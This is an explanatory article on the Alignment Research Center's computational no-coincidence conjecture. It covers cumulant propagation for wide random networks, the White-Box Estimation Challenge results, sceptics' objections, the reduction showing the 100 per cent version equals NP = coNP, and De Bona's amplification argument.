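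ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because its complexity would otherwise grow exponentially. For half-spaces, it replaces the product so far with the closest polynomial of degree d in x, where d is the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². A standard regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴ to find this polynomial, which is too slow. ARC reduced the total time to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε² by using Hermite polynomials, a family suited to the bell curve. Sampling takes about kn/ε², so ARC's algorithm is fast enough unless 1/ε exceeds about 2^√n.

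More generally, the simplification should keep whatever is most likely to affect the final average. That depends on the remaining factors, whose distribution is known in advance. The algorithm can therefore use linear algebra to rank the components of the current product by their likely effect, and it discards the lowest-ranked ones.

For half-spaces and #3-SAT, the Alignment Research Center's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling for permanents of matrices whose entries are 0 or 1. If the entries are random signs, +1 or −1, the problem is trivial because the n! products in the permanent are uncorrelated. Their average is typically about 1/√(n!) in size, so it is hard to improve on an estimate of 0 by sampling. The methods work best when the factors are highly symmetric, which limits what we can conclude from them about more irregular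 functions.

### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a neural network in which every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Wu and colleagues drew the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 2/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. They aimed to estimate each output's average over random Gaussian inputs.

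Their algorithm, cumulant propagation, computes how the distribution of the neurons' values changes from layer to layer. The first step is exact because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights, here about 2. After ReLU, the mean is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.56, which the algorithm computes from the weights without running the network.

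After the first ReLU the values are no longer Gaussian. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them with random weights, so its sum is close to Gaussian if the network is wide. A distribution's first-order cumulants are its means, and its second-order cumulants are its variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. It uses an exact formula to compute how the weights change them, and approximates the effect of ReLU with a truncated series of Hermite polynomials.

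The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, and storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to nᴷ when K is at least 3. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² because each run uses about n² multiplications per layer. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial in place of ReLU, and it requires a target ε² no larger than about 1/n².

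Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once need separate treatment, because a neuron's variance does not shrink with width, while the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n. When Wu and colleagues left out their two corrections for this, the error stopped falling as the network got wider. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that it had the general algorithm in 2022 and found these details only after it made beating sampling the goal. This is some evidence that the new target is useful for research, even if it leaves questions about explanations open.

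In experiments on ReLU networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) and 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had about 10 to 100 times less error. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4. But for the same running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to unoptimised code.

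The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test on networks 256 neurons wide, the network's output was 1 if a neuron's final sum exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, and sampling with that many runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability of a 1 falls below about 1 in 5,700. At about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30 per cent. It kept some advantage down to about 1 in 50 million, below which no method did much better than guessing zero.

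Most earlier theory of wide random networks fixes an input and averages over the weights. Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over the inputs, so each estimate is about one particular network. But their accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not rule out large errors on a network whose weights someone chose to cause them. Plain sampling would work as well on that network as on any other with the same output variance.

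### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth is the main weakness of cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly match this. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way. To encourage better methods, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026.

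Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd gives each program a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used or a set minimum share, whichever is larger. Lower scores are better. Contestants may use sampling, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

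The first phase did not support this. It used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

These were much better than plain Monte Carlo. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) collected the methods that others had published. Several entries used a Kerdock set to replace random inputs with 66,048 directions, arranged in opposite pairs and spread very evenly through the 256-dimensional input space. One team measured about 2.9 times as much error with independent random inputs as with this design. Another contestant proved that, for an infinitely wide model of these networks, no fixed set of the same size with non-negative weights could have an error more than about 0.02 per cent lower than this design's. Many entries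 also saved operations by skipping neurons that almost never became active.

Team Puffi's entry, the most substantial new mechanistic one in the census, reduced the error of cumulant propagation at K = 3 by 77 per cent, mainly by using a compressed description of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error also grew more slowly with depth, roughly as L^2.2 instead of L^2.7, but was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs. The entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, against about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling and 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the same team's best sampling-based entry.

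To find where mechanistic methods lose accuracy, another contestant supplied the exact means and covariances at every layer. An estimate using only these would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than Team Puffi's sampling. So a fairly simple description of each layer contains enough information for a good estimate, even at a depth of 32. The difficulty is obtaining that description with little compute and without letting errors build up.

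The census covers only methods that contestants chose to publish. According to its first instalment, *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had better scores than their own, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. AIcrowd's remark about the best methods is therefore better evidence of what succeeded than the census is.

The result counts against ARC's expectation for networks of this shape, but it does not refute the MSP, which allows the estimator to be slower than sampling by a constant factor. Team Puffi's score is only about 2.5 times that of plain sampling. A gap that kept growing with depth would be a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. The contest's failure to produce such a method in a few months is weak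 evidence that none exists.

For the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined an estimate from covariances (three-quarters of the weight) with one from sampling (one-quarter) and reported a smaller error than either produced alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered a separate $20,000 prize for the best algorithmic idea. ARC said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling.

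## The sceptics' case that some surprising circuits have no short explanation

ARC expects plenty of disagreement. ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He did his doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors, so his remark seems to be based on conversations rather than a survey. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a theorist who spent just over a year at ARC, explains why its author became sceptical of the whole agenda.

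The computer scientist Glauber De Bona proved in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. Anyone who finds the stronger version hard to believe therefore has another reason to doubt the original. Hilton replied that a strengthened version also seemed plausible to him.

Other objections come from readers who commented on ARC's post, usually in a few sentences.

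### Truths with no shortcut

One commenter called the general no-coincidence principle almost certainly false. Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

The commenter gives Skewes's number as an example of a pattern that breaks. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x, is slightly too high for every large x anyone has checked. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low, and later calculations suggest that this first happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. But there is a known reason both why the pattern lasts so long and why it breaks. The formula in effect counts the square of each prime as half a prime, which raises the estimate. Other terms fluctuate,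 and they only very rarely combine to outweigh the squares.

The long proofs come from Gödel's speed-up theorem. One example is a sentence stating that it has no proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols in a certain formal system. If the system proves only true statements, the sentence is true, because a shorter proof would prove something false. The system can prove the sentence by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it, but nobody could write that proof down. Our argument for its truth is short because it assumes that the system proves only true statements, which the system cannot prove about itself.

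Hilton answered that the reason given in a certificate need not be a proof, because the verifier only has to tell circuits that might have P from random ones. He recommended a paper by the mathematician John Conway, who calls a statement "probvious" if it has a convincing heuristic argument. The commenter objected that any system of heuristic arguments that a computer can check will also have limits, and hence its own Gödel sentence, which will look like a coincidence.

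The commenter also appealed to computational irreducibility, the idea that for many simple systems there is no faster way to learn what they will do than to run them. On this view most true statements have no explanation shorter than "we checked". The commenter agreed that a bias in the digits of π would need a reason, but expected the principle to fail for some systems resembling the Collatz problem. (That problem asks whether one always reaches 1 by repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding 1.)

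A truth can have a short certificate even if no explanation of it satisfies people. Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, describes a single axiom from which all of logic follows. A computer found the proof and anyone can verify each step, but Wolfram, who introduced the idea of irreducibility, still asks why the result is true. DeDeo and Kardes, in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, suggest that people explain such facts using simplifying steps they discover while searching for an answer. When there are no such steps, people instead give a mistake and its correction as the reason. The conjecture requires less than either kind of explanation, because a verifier can accept a machine proof that gives people no insight, as long as its length is polynomial.

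### Applying the objection to circuits

The most extreme speed-ups involve statements about infinitely many cases. P concerns only 2²ⁿ inputs, so a list of all their outputs always proves it. For the same reason, the halting problem does not matter here. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and the commenter took this to mean that no test can separate meaningful patterns from arbitrary ones. The relevant question is whether a circuit with P has a proof much shorter than the full list.

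The sceptic is probably right about proofs here. Consider a random logical formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, each of which is false for one-eighth of the possible settings of the variables. The expected number of settings that satisfy every clause is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁹²⁶, so practically all such formulas are unsatisfiable. But the shortest proof that a typical one is unsatisfiable in resolution, a standard proof system, grows exponentially with the number of variables.

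Such a formula can be turned into a circuit with n = 500 that leaves its first 1,000 bits unchanged, evaluates the formula on them, and negates the last 500 bits unless the formula is true. An input ending in 500 zeros is a hit exactly when its first 1,000 bits satisfy the formula. The circuit has P if the formula is unsatisfiable, and there may be no short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

The baseline verifier described earlier still accepts this circuit, because it accepts any circuit with an unusually short description that it can unpack quickly. The formula takes about 330,000 bits to write down, whereas a random circuit of this width has 125 million gates. The verifier would also accept the circuit of a satisfiable formula, but this does no harm because almost no random circuits are of this kind.

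Gödel's construction has the same problem. Suppose a circuit treats its first 2n bits as a possible proof of a contradiction in some formal system, and negates its last n bits unless the proof is valid. If the system is consistent, the circuit has no hits. A short program can generate these circuits for every n, so the baseline verifier accepts them without checking whether the system is consistent. A circuit that repeatedly applies one simple rule also has a short description, however unpredictable its output.

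So neither speed-up nor irreducibility gives a counterexample to the conjecture as ARC states it. Both are still problems for the informal principle, because a circuit's unusual simplicity does not explain why it has no hits.

The informal principle can also be defended, because many arbitrary truths are unsurprising. The commenter's example was a cellular automaton (a set of cells that all update by the same rule) that takes 15,000 bits to specify and runs for 15,000 steps without stopping. Even if each automaton had a 50 per cent chance of stopping at each step, about one of the 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ automata with 15,000-bit descriptions should run that long by luck. By Hilton's rule about bits of selection, its long run needs no explanation.

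The commenter imagined someone concluding from those 15,000 steps that the automaton never stops. Hilton distinguishes this kind of inference from the no-coincidence principle. If 11 per cent of the first million digits of π were 3s, someone reasoning by induction would predict that the excess continues, whereas someone applying the no-coincidence principle would predict only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not make it continue.

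Unlike the automaton's survival, P becomes much less likely as n grows. If each of the 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ automata produced a circuit that scrambled its bits like a random permutation, the expected number of circuits with P by luck would be about 2³¹⁸¹ at n = 13 and 2⁻⁸⁶³⁷ at n = 14.

### Luck in disguise

The conjecture faces a harder case when a program disguises one of the lucky circuits with four untouched bits by rewriting it as a different circuit that computes the same function. The baseline verifier may reject the result if the program makes so many random choices that recording them would take more space than the untouched bits save.

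Most cryptographers believe that programs can be disguised very strongly, using indistinguishability obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody limited to polynomial time could learn anything from the disguised program beyond its input-output behaviour. It adds that if an adversary disguised a network this way, the standard kind of analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

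The conjecture is less vulnerable, because nobody has to find the certificate by studying the disguised circuit. A verifier given the original circuit and every random choice made in rewriting it could replay the rewriting and confirm that the disguised circuit still returns four of its bits unchanged. The verifier would need one more rule to do this, but the rule would cause few false alarms because random circuits hardly ever return four bits unchanged.

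This deals with disguised untouched bits, but other structures might need other rules, and the conjecture requires a single algorithm that covers them all. The Alignment Research Center concedes in the same overview that it has no "periodic table of every type of structure" and no good general way to encode structure. A sceptic can therefore accept every example so far and still doubt that a single verifier could be complete.

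### Enough chances to get lucky

Another commenter guessed that the conjecture is false because a universe with enough chances to produce a coincidence will eventually produce one. The commenter likened a circuit with such a coincidence to Tom Bombadil, a character who has no explanation in Tolkien's mythology.

ARC chose P to meet this objection. There are infinitely many circuits, but the chance that a random circuit satisfies P falls very fast as n grows. So the expected number of circuits of ARC's kind that satisfy P by chance, over all n from 16 upwards, is only about 2⁻¹⁸⁴⁴.

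The Goldbach conjecture, which another reader suggested as a possible coincidence, also shows that infinitely many chances need not add up to one success. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. There are 127 ways to write 10,000 as such a sum and 5,402 ways to write 1,000,000. An exception therefore becomes less likely as the numbers grow, and the combined chance of one among all the large numbers is tiny. So the conjecture can be true without any special reason. A large exception would be a coincidence of the same sort as a large circuit that had P by luck.

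The reply assumes that circuits without structure behave like random permutations, and even with that assumption it is not a proof. This is why ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, ZFC can neither prove nor refute it.

For a particular verifier with fixed limits on its running time and on the length of certificates, the completeness clause says that every circuit with P has a certificate. If there were an exception, a finite computation could confirm it by trying every relevant input and every permitted certificate, so ZFC could prove the clause false. Therefore, if ZFC can neither prove nor refute the clause, the clause is true. ARC thinks someone could realistically find a verifier that probably works, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

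The absence of a proof therefore does little to support the sceptics, since ARC also predicts it. But without a proof, ARC lacks the usual way to persuade people who do not share its intuition.

### Small circuits

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that ARC has described only briefly. A commenter asked why anyone should expect a short explanation for a circuit drawn uniformly from all those that have property P and n layers. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small circuits and that one could see immediately why P held, but that the experiment leaves open what happens in large circuits. He did not say how big the small circuits were, how many ARC had examined, or what structures it found.

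The result is unsurprising, because a small circuit with P is far more likely to have it because of an unmixed bit than by luck. With n = 5 and five layers of ARC's random gates, about one draw in 260,000 has P because of an unmixed bit, compared with about one in 2 × 10¹⁴ by luck, if lucky cases are about as rare here as in a random permutation.

A uniform sample would therefore consist almost entirely of circuits that have P for obvious reasons, even if some others had P for no reason. A more demanding experiment would discard every circuit that a known rule accepts and look for P among the rest. The samples could also include circuits built to hide their structure.

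### Triangles, polygons and permanents

The principle is a theorem in the triangle setting that ARC studied before circuits. The graphs in that setting have three groups of n vertices, and each edge between groups is present with probability about n^−0.5. The theorem is that for every ε > 0, a single linear-time verifier works for all sufficiently large graphs with at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles. The certificates are no longer than a constant multiple of the number of edges.

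For n = 10,000, a random graph has about three million edges and a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. The threshold is above ten million triangles.

Hilton's hint for the polygon version is to write the number of polygons as the trace of a product of matrices. The same idea proves the triangle version. Let M₁ be the n × n matrix with a 1 for each edge between the first two groups and a 0 elsewhere, and let M₂ and M₃ be the matrices for the other two pairs of groups. The number of triangles is the trace of M₁M₂M₃, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Let p be the probability of an edge, and split M₁ into a matrix with p in every position and a remainder E.

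- The constant table contributes p times the number of two-edge paths through the third group. In a random graph this is about n^1.5. The verifier can count the paths in linear time from the number of edges at each vertex, and accept if there are far too many.
- The remainder contributes at most ‖E‖ × √(m₂m₃), where m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of edges in M₂ and M₃, and ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. In a random graph m₂ and m₃ are about n^1.5 and ‖E‖ is of order n^0.25, so this contribution is at most of order n^1.75.

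A graph with many more than n^1.75 triangles must therefore have too many edges, too many paths, or an unusually large ‖E‖. The verifier can check the first two without a certificate. In the third case, the certificate is a pair of vectors that shows the stretching, and checking it takes time proportional to the number of edges. Random graphs almost never have such a pair.

Two unrelated calculations give the same figure, n^1.75. Counting graphs suggests that chance should produce none much above this level, and linear algebra shows that every graph above it has a certificate. ARC hopes for this kind of agreement in circuits.

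But the proof also shows why ARC thought the setting too simple. Every excess of triangles has one of a few causes that a verifier can list in advance, while a circuit can combine its gates in far more varied ways. The extensions to polygons and permanents did not change ARC's mind, even though computing a permanent exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

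The theorem also concerns an excess, whereas P is an absence. This matters because it is often easy to certify that something is present. A large group of vertices that are all joined to one another may be very hard to find in an otherwise random graph, but a certificate can list them. An absence of triangles never meets ARC's standard for an outrageous coincidence, because a graph with no triangles is only about n^0.75 standard deviations below the mean and the standard requires about n. The triangle theorem therefore does not test the kind of case that P represents.

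### Why a counterexample is hard to exhibit

A single circuit cannot refute the conjecture, but finding one that has P and that a promising verifier rejects would be informative. At n = 16, an ordinary computer can easily confirm P by running a 4,096-gate circuit about 4.3 billion times. Showing that the circuit has no certificate is harder. For the baseline verifier, this would require ruling out every short description and every short proof.

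One commenter argued that nobody could ever prove a counterexample. It would have to be an infinite family of circuits that all have P but whose certificates grow faster than any polynomial. Proving that a family is a counterexample would require a proof that every member has P. That proof has some fixed length and, with small changes, could serve as the certificate for any circuit in the family, so a verifier that accepts proofs would accept them all.

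Neyman replied that this applies only to constructive refutations. Someone might instead show that for every verifier there is some circuit with P that it fails to accept, without identifying the circuit. Claude Shannon gave a non-constructive argument of this general kind when he showed by counting that almost all functions on n bits need circuits of exponential size, without exhibiting any such function.

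The commenter's argument also has a gap when the family is explicit. Suppose that for each n the family contains the first circuit, in some fixed order, that has P and that a given verifier rejects. This defines each circuit exactly, but finding it could take an enormous search. A proof about the whole family would help the verifier only if there were also a short proof that the circuit being checked belongs to the family. So the argument reliably rules out only families whose members a fast program can generate.

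Any refutation would also have to prove that NP and coNP differ. If they were equal, some verifier would accept exactly the circuits with P, which are rare enough to satisfy the soundness clause. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that NP contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

In the meantime, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can test its intuitions on smaller problems. Hilton wants it to look for concrete cases that would quickly lead it either to abandon those intuitions or to make them more convincing to others. On the related problem of finding structure and using it in estimates, ARC's 2026 overview says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

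## Whether 99 per cent is much easier than 100 per cent

If the soundness clause allowed no mistakes on circuits that lack P, the conjecture would become the claim that NP equals coNP. Most complexity theorists reject that claim, and Hilton confirmed to a reader that ARC does too. Anyone who rejects it but believes the conjecture must therefore think that 99 per cent is much easier to achieve than 100 per cent.

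### What happens at 100 per cent

One half of the equivalence holds because deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP. If NP equalled coNP, some polynomial-time verifier would accept exactly the circuits with P.

The other half needs a reduction, which is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. The Alignment Research Center starts from circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, outputs 1 on at least one input. Every problem in NP translates into this one, so every problem in coNP translates into the problem of deciding whether D is unsatisfiable.

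ARC turns D into a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, split into three blocks of n bits called x, y and z. C acts as follows.

- If D(x) = 1, C leaves all three blocks unchanged.
- If D(x) = 0, C leaves x and y unchanged and negates every bit of z.

C leaves x unchanged, so applying C a second time restores the original string, which makes C reversible. If an input ends in n zeros, then z is all zeros, and the output ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1 and in n ones if D(x) = 0. The hits are therefore exactly the inputs with z = 0 and D(x) = 1, so C has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

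For example, let n = 2 and let D output 1 only when its first bit is 1 and its second is 0. Of the sixteen inputs to C that end in 00, the four with x = 10 are hits, one for each value of y. If D instead computes "x₁ and not x₁", it never outputs 1, so all sixteen outputs end in 11 and C has P.

In the last step, ARC's footnote says that P is true if and only if D is satisfiable, but it should say unsatisfiable. As written, the step would make P at least as hard as the problems in NP, whereas ARC's main text correctly says that P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

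ARC describes what C computes but not how to build it from reversible gates. Evaluating D reversibly takes spare bits that start at 0, and C has only its own 3n wires. Jordan (2013) faced the same difficulty in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, which studies the problem of whether two reversible circuits agree on every input, and needed an ingenious construction to do without such bits. P is easier to handle because only inputs ending in zeros matter, and those zeros can serve as the spare bits.

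If D has g gates, it can be built into a reversible circuit on 3N bits, where N is at least g + 1 and large enough for x to fit in the first 2N bits. The circuit computes D's gates one at a time into g of the last N bits, flips another of those bits if the result is 0, and then undoes the computation in reverse order. An input ending in N zeros produces an output ending in N zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. This takes about 2g + 1 gates, which fit easily into ARC's N² layers if gates that do nothing fill the other places. ARC's random draw could therefore produce any of these circuits, so a verifier that never erred on random circuits would have to be right about all of them.

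Such a verifier would provide short certificates of unsatisfiability, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP. The two classes would then be equal because, as Jordan notes, if a problem were in NP but not in coNP, its complement (the same question with yes and no swapped) would be in coNP but not in NP.

### Why ARC expects a large gap

Hilton's explanation is that 99 per cent of random objects look random, but not 100 per cent. His example is a long random string of n bits, which almost certainly has between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros and no run of √n alternating bits. Among strings of ten million bits, only about one in 4 billion has a percentage of zeros outside that range, but these exceptions include the string made entirely of zeros.

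A verifier allowed no errors has to determine whether each circuit has P, but one that may wrongly accept 1 per cent of random circuits only has to detect structure that could give a circuit P and that random circuits rarely have. Hilton suggests that it could begin by comparing the proportions of different gates with those in a random circuit. At n = 20, for instance, a random circuit has 8,000 gates, each with a 1 in 8 chance of mapping 000 to itself. About 1,000 gates should do so, with a standard deviation of about 30. If the verifier accepted every circuit with fewer than 850 or more than 1,150 such gates, it would wrongly accept fewer than one random circuit in a million.

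The reduction proves that P is hard to certify in the worst case, but the allowance also removes the difficulty of the circuits it produces. All of them return their first 2N bits unchanged, so the verifier could run a circuit on one fixed input and accept it if those bits came back the same. At N = 20, a random permutation would pass this test with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The verifier could therefore accept every circuit that the reduction produces without learning anything about whether D is satisfiable.

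Someone could disguise these circuits, for example by scrambling the first 2N bits at the end. The verifier would then need a certificate that describes the scrambling. The completeness clause still has no exceptions, so such a certificate must exist for every disguise, and Hilton's argument does not establish that it does. The argument explains why the allowance helps with circuits whose structure someone can point out. For other circuits, the claim depends on the no-coincidence principle.

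The exact figure, 99 per cent, matters little to ARC. Neyman called it a lazy way to avoid specifying how the allowed error rate should depend on n and on the verifier's resources. He suspects the conjecture would still hold if the verifier could wrongly accept only an exponentially small share of circuits. He also suspects it would hold with 1 − ε in place of 99 per cent, for any fixed ε above zero, if the certificates or the running time could grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. With a lower allowed error rate, the verifier must check more carefully that the structure it has found could produce P.

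### Why a refutation would be hard to prove

As noted earlier, a refutation would have to prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP (here P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, not property P). The second inequality follows from the first because swapping an algorithm's yes and no answers solves the complementary problem. If P and NP were equal, NP would therefore contain the complement of each of its problems, and would equal coNP.

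De Bona drew this conclusion in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. He is inclined to think the conjecture is false but expects that to be rather hard to prove. A refutation would have to prove more than NP ≠ coNP, because it would have to rule out verifiers that make some mistakes as well as those that make none. A proof of NP ≠ coNP alone would therefore leave the conjecture open.

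AI systems have recently proved a related separation. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. This means that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. P versus NP itself was still unsolved five days later, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) appeared. The VP ≠ VNP proofs weaken the assumption that such questions will stay open for decades, but refuting ARC's conjecture would still require proving P ≠ NP.

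### Reducing the share of mistakes

De Bona asked whether a verifier that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of circuits could help build one that makes fewer mistakes. His method runs the verifier on both the original circuit and a translation of it.

Suppose the conjecture is true, and let V₀ be a verifier that satisfies it. Let F₀ be the set of V₀'s false alarms, the circuits that have hits but that V₀ accepts with some certificate. F₀ makes up at most 1 per cent of random circuits with hits. Deciding whether a circuit belongs to F₀ is in NP, because a hit and a certificate that V₀ accepts together prove that it does.

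The reduction above shows that deciding whether a circuit has a hit is as hard as any problem in NP. So some polynomial-time translation f₀ maps circuits to circuits such that f₀(C) has a hit exactly when C is in F₀. The new verifier V₁ accepts C only if it receives two certificates, one with which V₀ accepts C and another with which V₀ accepts f₀(C).

If C has P, it is not a false alarm, so f₀(C) has no hits. Both circuits then have P, so V₀ accepts both and V₁ still satisfies the completeness clause. If C is a false alarm, f₀(C) has a hit, and V₀ may well reject f₀(C), in which case V₁ avoids one of V₀'s mistakes.

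The method fails if V₀ also wrongly accepts all the translated circuits. De Bona rules this out with an assumption he calls Reduction-Regularity. It applies to every problem L in NP whose yes instances all have hits and make up at most 1 per cent of the random circuits with hits. Under the assumption, each such L has a polynomial-time translation f to the problem of having a hit such that, if C is random and f(C) has a hit, f(C) lies outside L with probability at least δ. Here δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every L.

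With L = F₀, this means that V₀ rejects the translations of at least a share δ of its false alarms. V₁ therefore wrongly accepts at most 10⁻²(1 − δ) of random circuits with hits. V₁ has its own, smaller set of false alarms, so the step can be repeated with a new translation. After m rounds, the share is at most

10⁻²(1 − δ)ᵐ.

To bring 0.01(1 − δ)ᵐ down to at most ε, the number of rounds m must be at least log(100ε)/log(1 − δ). For example, if δ = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁶, then (1/2)ᵐ must be at most 10⁻⁴, which takes 14 rounds.

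Each round also makes the verifier slower. Suppose the original certificates have length |C|^α, where |C| is the size of the circuit, and every translation takes time |C|^γ. A translated circuit can then have size |C|^γ, and after m rounds the verifier may have to handle a circuit of size |C|^(γᵐ). De Bona's bound on the certificate length becomes |C|^(αγᵐ), and the exponent in the running time also grows by a factor of γᵐ. The table gives this factor for ε = 10⁻⁶.

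| δ | Rounds needed | Growth of the exponent if γ = 1.1 | Growth of the exponent if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3.8 | 16,384 |
| 0.1 | 88 | about 4,400 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |

For a fixed ε, these bounds are still polynomials, so the conjecture holds with 1 − ε in place of 99 per cent. But the bounds grow exponentially with 1/ε. When δ = 1/2 and γ = 2, each halving of ε squares the bound on the running time. De Bona's theorem therefore does not extend the result from 99 per cent to 100 per cent, because the bound is no longer polynomial if ε has to shrink quickly as circuits grow.

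The theorem also depends on Reduction-Regularity, and Hilton said he did not see why that should be true. De Bona thinks it is quite reasonable, but acknowledges that the structure that misled the verifier might survive the translation. He suggests translating the problem first into satisfiability and then into reversible circuits, which would probably remove that structure.

But the second of those steps can itself add structure. ARC's translation from satisfiability always produces a circuit that returns its first 2n bits unchanged. If V₀ accepts every such circuit, as the single-run test above would, it accepts every translated circuit, so the extra check catches nothing.

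Other translations face a similar problem with the baseline verifier described earlier, which accepts circuits with unusually short descriptions. A short description of C, together with the fixed program for the translation, is a description of f(C). If f(C) is larger than C, this description will usually be short enough relative to the size of f(C) that the verifier accepts f(C), provided its time limit is long enough to run the translation. To satisfy Reduction-Regularity, a translation would have to produce smaller circuits or take too long for the verifier to run. Nothing rules out such a translation, but it would not be a standard one.

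### When fewer mistakes become none

In the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona described an earlier version of his result that has a much shorter running time but needs a stronger assumption, namely that at least a share δ of the translated false alarms are rejected by both the latest verifier and the original V₀. Each round then adds only one check by V₀, on one translated circuit. If every translation takes time at most |C|^γ, with the same γ in every round, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, and hence to log(1/ε).

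Neyman replied that this would prove too much. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so an exponentially small ε rules out even one mistake. At n = 20 there are about 2^186,136 circuits of ARC's kind, so if the share of false alarms is below 2^−186,136, there are none. Reaching that share would take about 186,130 rounds with δ = 1/2. The number of rounds grows only about as fast as the length of the circuit's description, so the total running time would remain polynomial. The verifier would then never err, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

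Neyman doubted that anyone could show such an equivalence fairly easily. For anyone who shares ARC's view that the conjecture is true and that NP ≠ coNP, the argument is a reason to reject De Bona's stronger assumptions. A sceptic who found those assumptions convincing could use it to argue that the conjecture is false.

De Bona conceded that a fixed γ is quite optimistic. One reason to doubt it is that the translation in each round has to express, as a circuit, whether the current verifier wrongly accepts C. The usual way of doing this writes out the verifier's whole computation, so the translated circuit is at least as large as the verifier's running time. The next verifier is slower because it has to process that circuit, and the next translation is larger still. De Bona noted that if translation time grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, the verifier's running time is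 again exponential in 1/ε, even under the stronger assumption.

### Refuting random formulas

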